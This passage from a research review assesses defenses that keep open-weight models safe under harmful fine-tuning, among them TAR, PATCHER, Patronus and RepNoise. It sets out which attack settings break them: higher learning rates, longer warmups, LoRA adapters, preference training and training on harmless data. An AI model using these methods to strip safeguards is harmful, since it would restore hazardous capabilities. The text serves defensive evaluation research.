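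In another test, PATCHER's developers varied the number of attack steps and kept the dataset the same. PATCHER reduced the attack success rate by an average of 40% to 51% compared with ordinary safety training, depending on the test requests. The gap stayed about the same as the attacks became longer. Longer runs hurt PATCHER less than larger datasets did, possibly because extra steps after the first pass through the data only repeat the same examples.

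MLAC's protection had also lasted far beyond its 16 simulated steps, although only for a tiny model and one narrow task.

Patronus, the defense for image generators, simulates 20 fine-tuning steps at a time. Li and colleagues found that attackers with fewer than 2,000 images and 500 steps could not break it, though with more images and steps the model occasionally produced unsafe images again. Two earlier defenses could be broken with 200 images and fewer than 20 steps. Li and colleagues estimate that Patronus forces an attacker to use ten times as much data and 25 times as much computation. That is a useful increase, but 500 steps of fine-tuning still take little computation.

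Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced KT-IPA in *On Weaponization-Resistant Large Language Models with Prospect Theoretic Alignment* and report that it withstands 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the longest run claimed. Their tests follow TAR's and use the same 8-billion-parameter model, with up to 28 attackers that differ in data, optimizer, learning rate and number of examples per step.

Cheng and colleagues count a safeguard as resistant if accuracy on hazardous questions, averaged over the test attackers, stays below a threshold close to chance. If just one of the 28 attackers succeeded, restoring accuracy from 25% to 70.5%, the average would rise by only 1.6 points.

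### Learning rates and optimizers

Both TAR and PATCHER can fail when only the learning rate changes. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance varied at some learning rates outside the range simulated during training, which they attribute to the choice of training attackers.

PATCHER simulates a single learning rate and a single optimizer, so the effect of changing either is easy to see. The table compares the standard test with attacks that each differ from it in one setting. The figures are again averages over three sets of test requests.

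| Change from the standard test | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Learning rate doubled | 57.3% | 44.7% |
| Learning rate raised further (two settings) | 79.9%, 70.2% | 64.4%, 59.1% |
| More examples per step (two settings) | 37.4%, 31.9% | 31.3%, 19.7% |
| Learning rate varied during the run (two ways) | 39.8%, 38.9% | 28.0%, 23.9% |
| Another common optimizer | 55.7% | 44.9% |

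Doubling the learning rate more than doubled the attack success rate against PATCHER. In the standard test, PATCHER cut the success rate by 59%. Under the changed settings, the reduction was at most 39%, and in about half of them it was 22% or less. PATCHER still did better than ordinary training in every setting. Its developers ran the standard test with five random seeds but report no spread across seeds for the other settings, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

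They also tried Muon, an optimizer that rescales whole matrices of updates. The attack succeeded 4.0% of the time against PATCHER and 7.1% of the time against ordinary safety training. Because it usually failed even against a nearly undefended model, the test provides almost no evidence about PATCHER. The same problem may affect some of TAR's six attackers with new optimizers. Two of these optimizers normally need much higher learning rates than AdamW, but they ran at the same rates as the simulated AdamW attackers.

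Patronus is a better test of random variation because its training attackers differ much more from one another. It draws from 56 combinations of two optimizers, four learning rates and seven batch sizes (numbers of examples per step), and also varies the amount of data and the run length. Li and colleagues then attacked the decoder, the part of the model that produces the final picture, with optimizers that included some not used in training. They measured the decoder's error in reproducing unsafe images. An attacker wants to bring this error close to the original decoder's, which was about 0.003.

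After 50 steps, the most successful simulated optimizer had reduced the error to 0.019 and the most successful new one to 0.022, so Patronus resisted the new optimizer about as well as the simulated one. Learning rates below and between the simulated values also left the error well above the original level, as one would hope from broad random variation.

But the test was short, and with the simulated optimizer the error was still falling quickly at the end, from 0.032 to 0.019 in the last ten steps. The other main part of the model, which forms the image before decoding, looked more vulnerable. The same two optimizers brought its error close to that of the unprotected model, although Li and colleagues report that it still produced no unsafe images. They credit the variety of simulated attackers for the protection against new settings, but they do not compare Patronus with a version trained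 against a single setting. Patronus had little effect on ordinary use. Its harmless pictures were about as good as the original model's, and it wrongly blocked about 1% of harmless requests.

The TAR and PATCHER papers both propose simulating more learning rates and optimizers to fix the remaining weaknesses. This would probably help against the added settings, and perhaps against values in between. But an attacker who has the published weights can use a setting that still wasn't simulated.

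### Adapters and new training objectives

TAR and PATCHER simulate attackers who change all the weights, so LoRA counts as a different method. Tamirisa and colleagues name adapters and learning rates as TAR's two main weaknesses. TAR has been trained only on the paths that full fine-tuning takes, and an adapter attack reaches its result by a different path. The defense can therefore fail against adapters even though they can make only a small subset of the changes available to an attacker who trains all the weights.

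For PATCHER, the learning rate mattered more than the adapter itself. At the learning rate used in PATCHER's simulated attacks, attacks with a small adapter succeeded about 1% of the time with or without PATCHER. Attacks with a larger adapter succeeded 10.3% of the time against PATCHER and 8.9% against ordinary safety training. These attacks were too weak to show a difference between the defenses. At a higher learning rate, the small adapter succeeded 61.0% of the time against PATCHER and 67.5% against ordinary training, while the larger adapter succeeded 63.3% of the time against PATCHER and 73.9% against ordinary training. PATCHER therefore gave only slightly more protection than ordinary training against the stronger adapter attacks.

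PATCHER doesn't seem to make adapters less useful to honest users, although its developers worry that it does. After attacks with two adapters at the lower rate, in which most of the data were mathematics problems, the PATCHER models solved 16.6% and 20.0% of the test problems, compared with 29.6% after fine-tuning of all the weights. But models with ordinary safety training solved only 16.0% with either adapter.

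Patronus did better against adapters. Li and colleagues attacked its image-forming network with adapters of six sizes, and the error on unsafe images stayed far above its original level with all six.

Neither AntiDote's training nor VAA's includes an ordinary attack path, so every real fine-tuning attack uses a different method from those simulated in training. PATCHER's developers classify AntiDote as a defense designed mainly for adapter attacks and leave it out of their comparison.

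Unseen attackers can also differ from the simulated ones in their training objective. The simulated attackers in PATCHER train the model to give harmful answers. PATCHER's developers also tested it against attackers who first train the model to stop refusing, and against attackers who first train the model to prefer a harmful answer over a refusal. Both kinds of attacker then use ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers.

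| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Brief training against refusals | 21.3% | 28.1% |
| Longer training against refusals | 36.5% | 29.9% |
| Preference training (two settings) | 46.8%, 40.7% | 44.6%, 42.1% |

PATCHER's advantage almost disappeared when the attacker used preference training, and in two of the four cases ordinary safety training did better. After 500 steps of preference training, safe answers had become much less likely, even though PATCHER keeps them likely when the attacker only trains on harmful answers. PATCHER's developers conclude that the two objectives push the weights in different directions, and that PATCHER protects against only the latter.

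PATCHER did generalize to prompt attacks, in which the attacker leaves the weights unchanged and looks for prompts that get around the refusals. On AdvBench, it lowered the success rates of three such attacks from 53.5% to 15.0%, from 12.0% to 1.5%, and from 95.5% to 53.5%, compared with ordinary safety training. On all three, it did at least as well as latent adversarial training, a method designed for prompt attacks. Surprisingly, the protection carried over better to prompt attacks than to some other forms of fine-tuning. Prompt attacks can't change the weights, so they may be easier to resist once refusals no longer depend on small details of the model's internal state.

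### Disagreements between tests

TAR's performance depends heavily on who trains it. When PATCHER's developers reran TAR's refusal training on their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, it did worse than ordinary safety training. In the standard test, attacks succeeded an average of 88.1% of the time against TAR, compared with 51.1% against ordinary training.

This was probably not a fair test of TAR, because PATCHER's developers trained it against much smaller simulated attacks to save computation. They also gave the tamper-resistance loss a weight of 4, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues report a weight of 0.1 for refusals. TAR is meant to strengthen an existing safeguard, but the starting model had no safety training. On the larger Llama-3-8B, the version released by TAR's developers did better than ordinary safety training on two of the three sets of test requests and worse on the third. PATCHER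 did better than both on all three sets.

PATCHER protected larger models less. It reduced the attack success rate by 59% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 4 billion and 40% for Llama-3-8B. The developers tested no larger models, so it is unclear whether the decline continues.

The size of PATCHER's advantage also depends on which language model judges the answers. The main results use Qwen3-Max and count an answer as harmful only if it gets the highest score on a five-point scale. PATCHER's developers repeated the standard test with four other judges. For ordinary safety training, the average attack success rate was 51.1% under Qwen3-Max but 13.5% to 21.6% under the other judges. For PATCHER, it was 10.2% to 16.9% under the other judges. PATCHER reduced the rate relative to ordinary safety training under every judge, but by 22% to 27% under the other four, compared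 with 59% under Qwen3-Max.

A student labeled 650 answers by hand to check the main judge, Qwen3-Max. The student agreed with 74% to 81% of Qwen3-Max's "harmful" labels, depending on the set of test requests. Qwen3-Max flagged 69% to 87% of the answers that the student considered harmful. This agreement is reasonable, but errors of this size can easily hide a small difference between two defenses, and the weakest results for unseen attackers, such as those for preference training, involve differences of only a few points.

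How much PATCHER reduces general ability is hard to judge from these tests, because its developers give no scores for a model with neither PATCHER nor ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the PATCHER model scored 41.9% on MMLU and 13.7% on a test of following instructions, compared with 35.7% and 13.3% for the model with ordinary safety training. PATCHER therefore reduces general ability no more than ordinary safety training does.

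### Variety at equal cost

No published experiment seems to vary the diversity of simulated fine-tuning attackers while keeping compute fixed. The TAR, PATCHER and Patronus papers do not include one. Such an experiment would most directly test whether random variation itself protects against unseen attackers, since a defense can also improve because it trains against longer attacks or more of them.

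TAR's comparison with and without mixed-data attackers comes closest. The two versions used about the same compute if both made 750 updates, but Tamirisa and colleagues do not confirm that they did. The experiment also compares only two sets of training attackers, and the developers added the mixed-data attackers because they knew these would address a weakness. To test random variation, developers would have to add attackers without knowing which attacks the defense would later face.

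Results for image models are less encouraging about small increases in variety. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) examines defenses that try to stop a model from learning to imitate a particular artist. The defender normally simulates an attacker who describes the training pictures with one fixed prompt. When the defender used five prompts, all containing the artist's name, the model stayed protected against an attacker who used one of the five. An attacker whose prompts did not match them could still teach the model the artist's style. But five similar prompts cover very little of what an attacker could write, so a much broader set might still work.

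The experiments on run length leave the same question open. PATCHER's versions with 50 and 300 simulated steps both had 15 rounds of attack, so the longer attacks used six times as much attack computation in total. With the same computation as 15 attacks of 300 steps, PATCHER could simulate 90 attacks of 50 steps, each with its own data, optimizer and learning rate. The longer attacks would probably prepare it better for an attacker who uses BeaverTails and the simulated learning rate, but the 90 shorter ones might prepare it better for one who doubles the learning rate or trains on Toxic-DPO.

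## Tests by independent researchers

Independent researchers have broken TAR and several other defenses that did well in their developers' tests, often by changing a published attack only slightly. They also found a bug that had made the attacks used to test TAR more like the ones simulated in its training than its developers realized.

### What successful and failed attacks can show

A claim that a defense withstands every attacker in a stated set is a worst-case claim, so one successful attacker from that set refutes it. If developers say that a model resists 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology texts, a single run of that length that restores the model's knowledge disproves that claim. The number of failed runs doesn't matter, because a real attacker would keep the successful copy. The same run wouldn't refute a claim about average users. It also concerns only one released model, so a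 better version of the method might still work.

A failed attack is weaker evidence about a defense than a successful one, because the tester may have chosen a poor learning rate or made a programming mistake. Statistical bounds for random samples of attackers don't help much, because testers usually choose their attacks deliberately. Repeating an attack a few times can also miss a weakness. If an attack succeeds with one in ten orderings of its data, there is a 73% chance that three repeats will all fail.

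Zloczower and colleagues cite a simple check from research on adversarial examples, which is to double the number of attack steps and see whether the attacker does better. If so, the original test stopped too early. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

### Small changes to published attacks

Qi and colleagues began with attacks from the original evaluations of TAR and RepNoise. TAR's developers had tested it against 28 attackers and originally claimed that it resisted as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

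Qi and colleagues repeated three of these attacks five times each with different random seeds, using the developers' code and released biosecurity model. Each attack trained the model for 1,000 steps on the biology passages from the Pile that TAR had used in its simulated attacks. TAR's developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the other raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack reached more than 60%, compared with about 71% for the undefended model. The published figures were within the range of the new results, so the developers had reported them correctly but had seen only part of the variation.

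One of these attackers used the same texts, optimizer, learning rate and number of examples per step as one of TAR's simulated attackers. The two differed only in run length and the order of the examples.

Qi and colleagues then replaced the developers' training program with a widely used one from the AI company Hugging Face. With the same data and settings, the attacks on TAR became more reliable. The change had an even larger effect on RepNoise, whose defended model became as harmful as the undefended one. RepNoise's original test program had also trained the attacked model to predict padding, the filler that makes all examples equally long, which probably weakened the attack.

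The RepNoise test was also flawed because about three quarters of its requests appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with entirely separate data and again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

Qi and colleagues made one unreliable attack on TAR succeed consistently by changing only its learning-rate schedule. The original attack used a warmup, raising the learning rate gradually from a very low value over 30 steps. They extended the warmup to 100 steps and let the rate decline afterwards. They estimated that the new attack took no more computation than the old one.

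They designed this attack after noticing that TAR's gradients were extremely large in the first few steps of fine-tuning. They suspect that some attacks fail because the resulting jumps in the weights damage the model. A long warmup avoids this damage by keeping the early steps small. All six of TAR's simulated biosecurity attackers started at their full learning rate, so the defense wasn't trained against a gentler start. Adding warmups to the simulations might remove this weakness, but the new defense could depend on some other feature that the simulated attacks share.

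Qi and colleagues also confirmed that LoRA attacks largely defeat TAR, as its developers had already reported. They think such defenses may still be useful, since even an imperfect one may make attacks harder. In their tests, TAR still made some of the original attacks less reliable.

### The fault in TAR's data order

TAR's developers could not easily notice how much their results depended on the order of the examples, because their software wasn't shuffling them as intended. The code asked for a random order and let the tester choose a seed, but a Hugging Face library that prepares the data for training on several processors could replace that seed with a default one. Qi and colleagues found that the library could also switch off shuffling altogether. They avoided both problems by shuffling the dataset before passing it to the library.

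Tamirisa and colleagues investigated and found that their test attackers had received examples only in orders that the simulated attackers had also used, so repeating a test with a new seed did not expose the defense to a new order. The roughly 6,000 passages in this attack can be ordered in practically unlimited ways, and a real attacker has no reason to choose an order from the developer's training run.

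TAR clearly overfit to its simulator. Part of its apparent durability depended on a fixed data order, which the simulations and tests shared but real attacks lack. The tests seemed to measure generalization because their attackers differed from the simulated ones in run length and often in other settings. The developers had no reason to list data order as a setting to vary, because they thought they were already varying it.

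After correcting the fault, Tamirisa and colleagues also saw results vary with the order of the data. The plateau in the attacker's loss was stable for about 500 steps, but not for 1,000. They posted a corrected version of their paper in February 2025. In its abstract, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, rather than the thousands they had claimed before.

In their reply, they stress that the plateau lasted 500 steps for nearly all of their attackers, even with new data orders, although the simulated attacks had only 64 steps. The corrected tests do show protection against longer attacks and new data orders, so the fault explains only part of the original result. The corrected claim is also consistent with the successful attacks by Qi and colleagues, which ran for 1,000 steps.

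However, the reply doesn't address the attack with the longer warmup, and Tamirisa and colleagues still report uneven resistance to attacks that use LoRA or some learning rates outside the simulated range.

### Knowledge that remained in the model

Qi and colleagues found that the first released version of TAR's biosecurity model still had much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. In the standard test, it answered about 25% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, no better than guessing. They then put the same questions into Llama 3's conversation format and asked people or another AI model to identify the chosen answer in each reply. Accuracy rose above 45%, which shows that some safeguards fail without any fine-tuning.

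Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to contaminated training data. The text meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities included a lot of the biology the safeguard was meant to suppress. They cleaned the data and retrained the model with the same method and settings, and Qi and colleagues confirmed that the new version no longer had this weakness.

The new version was worse at answering harmless biology questions. When asked what microbiology is, it produced a string of unrelated word fragments and symbols. Qi and colleagues used perplexity to measure the fluency of its answers to 100 basic biology questions. Perplexity is higher when a text is harder for another language model to predict. The average was 3.8 for the original Llama model, 5.0 for the first TAR version and 16.4 for the new one. The new version also fulfilled 18.8% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, which covers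 many subjects besides biology, compared with 4.3% for the original model.

Fine-tuning on harmless data largely undid both defenses. When Qi and colleagues used the longer warmup and fine-tuned the new TAR model only on biology texts that it was meant to retain, it recovered much of its accuracy on hazardous questions. Training RepNoise on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. The harmless data didn't contain the harmful information, so the defenses can't have removed it from the models. Defenders therefore have to prepare for attackers who train on almost any data, not just those who have the right harmful data.

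### Fifteen defenses with four types of loss

The failures of TAR and RepNoise could be specific to those two methods. Zloczower and colleagues therefore examined fifteen defenses and sorted their training objectives into four types, which they call loss templates. Each template adds to an ordinary loss, which keeps the released model safe and useful.

| Type of loss | What the defender trains for | Defenses |
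|---|---|---|
| Limited disturbances | Safe behavior despite small changes to the weights or internal activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | Internal activations that carry little useful information about harmful text | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
| Simulated attack | A chosen outcome after a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, part of KT-IPA |
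| Coupling | Loss of general ability when the model improves at harmful tasks | SEAM, SDD |

The boundaries aren't sharp. AntiDote, for example, generates adversarial adapters during training, and Zloczower and colleagues also discuss it as a simulated-attack method. LoX changes the weights directly, without further training.

The general form of the simulated-attack loss is

L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ, D_h).

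Here L_align is the ordinary loss, θ′ denotes the weights after a simulated attack on harmful data D_h, and R penalizes whatever the defender wants to avoid at θ′. In MLAC and TAR, R penalizes a successful attack. CTRAP instead trains the attacked model to give a fixed error message in ordinary conversations, so that anyone who removes the safeguards ends up with a useless model.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four types have the same weakness. Each assumes a limited attack, such as a small disturbance or a short attack, and nothing maintains the protection after release. An attacker who keeps training may eventually move the model outside the region where the defense works. This argument is plausible but not a proof, because a defense could work far beyond the conditions simulated in training.

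### Longer attacks on six defenses

To test the argument, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defenses to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. The defenses were Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. The researchers then attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 attacks. Each attack trained a LoRA adapter on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails for three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps. At 21 points during each attack, the researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT and general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

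In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

The table gives four results at the highest learning rate. They include the main exceptions to the general pattern.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness at the end | General ability at release | General ability at the end |
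|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | At most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable, which is the worst outcome for the defender. The attack on CTRAP lowered the model's general ability, but by much less than CTRAP is designed to. VAA did better. On Qwen3, the attacked model became moderately harmful but ended up roughly as accurate as random guessing, so the attacker gained little. On Zephyr, harmfulness stayed very low at every learning rate, but VAA had already greatly reduced the model's general ability before the attack, from 0.664 to 0.425.

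It isn't clear why VAA worked on Zephyr. The method groups safety examples by whether the model forgets them in a trial attack, and it emphasizes the group that performs worse. That emphasis might help, but VAA gave almost no protection on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate.

Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, but this count includes increases of any size, and the smallest was only 0.022. All the attacks also used the same dataset, training objective and random seed. A single seed is enough to show that an attack can succeed, but VAA's resistance on Zephyr might not hold with a different ordering of the data or a longer attack.

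The study is only indirect evidence about broad randomization, because none of the six defenses tested trains against a wide range of simulated fine-tuning runs. Booster and CTRAP simulate attacks, but for only one step each, and TAR was not tested. The failure of the six defenses shows that narrow preparation often doesn't last, but a defense trained against long and varied attacks might do better.

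### TAR's low score in TamperTest

In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) compared eleven open-weight models, including TAR, throughout an attack rather than only at the end. A model that stays safe for 400 steps is more useful to a defender than one that fails after 50, even if both are equally safe at the end. Every 100 steps, they measured safety S, the share of hazardous biology questions the model got wrong, and general ability C, its average accuracy on three other tests. They call the area under the curve of S × C the tamper resistance integral, which lies between 0 and 1 when divided by the length of the attack.

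TAR came last, with a score that the paper gives as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another, both below the next-lowest model's 0.194. The undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316, and a Llama model trained with latent adversarial training (LAT), which simulates disturbances to a model's internal activations, scored 0.321. The difference between the undefended and LAT models is too small to mean much, because changing the number of examples per step from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's score by about 0.02.

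TAR averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for general ability. Random guessing would give about 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for general ability, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. Whether this counts as a failure of the defense depends partly on when the model lost its ability. Tamirisa and colleagues regard a loss during an attack as the attacker's problem, whereas TamperTest counts it against the defense. But Qi and colleagues found that TAR had already removed much of the model's ability before any attack, and that loss affects honest users.

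The combined score also doesn't distinguish models that resist fine-tuning from models that never learned much biology, because both count as safe. The highest-scoring model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, had no special defense against fine-tuning.

TamperTest provides little evidence of whether TAR resists unfamiliar attackers, because three of its four attacks used data like that in TAR's simulations, and all four used one of the simulated learning rates. The attacks differed from the simulations mainly in running longer and using fewer examples per step.

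### TamperBench's search for effective attacks

A fixed list of attacks can miss the settings that work best against a particular defense. For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues therefore used a search program to try 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack, for a total of 7,560 trials across 21 models and nine attacks. Two of the attacks represent accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, six train on harmful data, and one disturbs the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

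The most effective attack overall was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful answers using prompts designed to get around refusals. It produced the highest harmfulness in 14 of the 21 models, with an average of 0.84. But ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights reached 0.82, so jailbreak-tuning gave attackers little advantage once they had searched for good settings.

The most harmful attack on the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.88 on StrongREJECT. The most harmful attack on the version of TAR released by its developers scored 0.12 lower, one of the few measurable benefits from any defense in the comparison. However, TAR also reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability, from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The comparison also included LAT and ReFAT,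 which simulates disabling a model's refusals during training. Neither clearly reduced harmfulness after attacks.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models themselves, using the settings from the original papers. TAR lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. With Booster, average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on the two models for which they report this comparison.

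These defenses might have failed because their settings didn't suit the new models. To check, Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful, and searched for the strongest attack within these limits on each undefended model. They then tuned Booster and a version of TAR to withstand that attack, and searched again for the attacker's best settings against each tuned defense.

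Tuning a defense against one weak attack protected it from other weak attacks but gave almost no protection from strong ones. With tuning, harmfulness after a weak attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B and from 0.39 to 0.22 for TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attacker could choose new settings within the same limits on steps and harmful data, so the defenses had not merely adapted to one attack. When the researchers removed those limits, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 against every version of both defenses.
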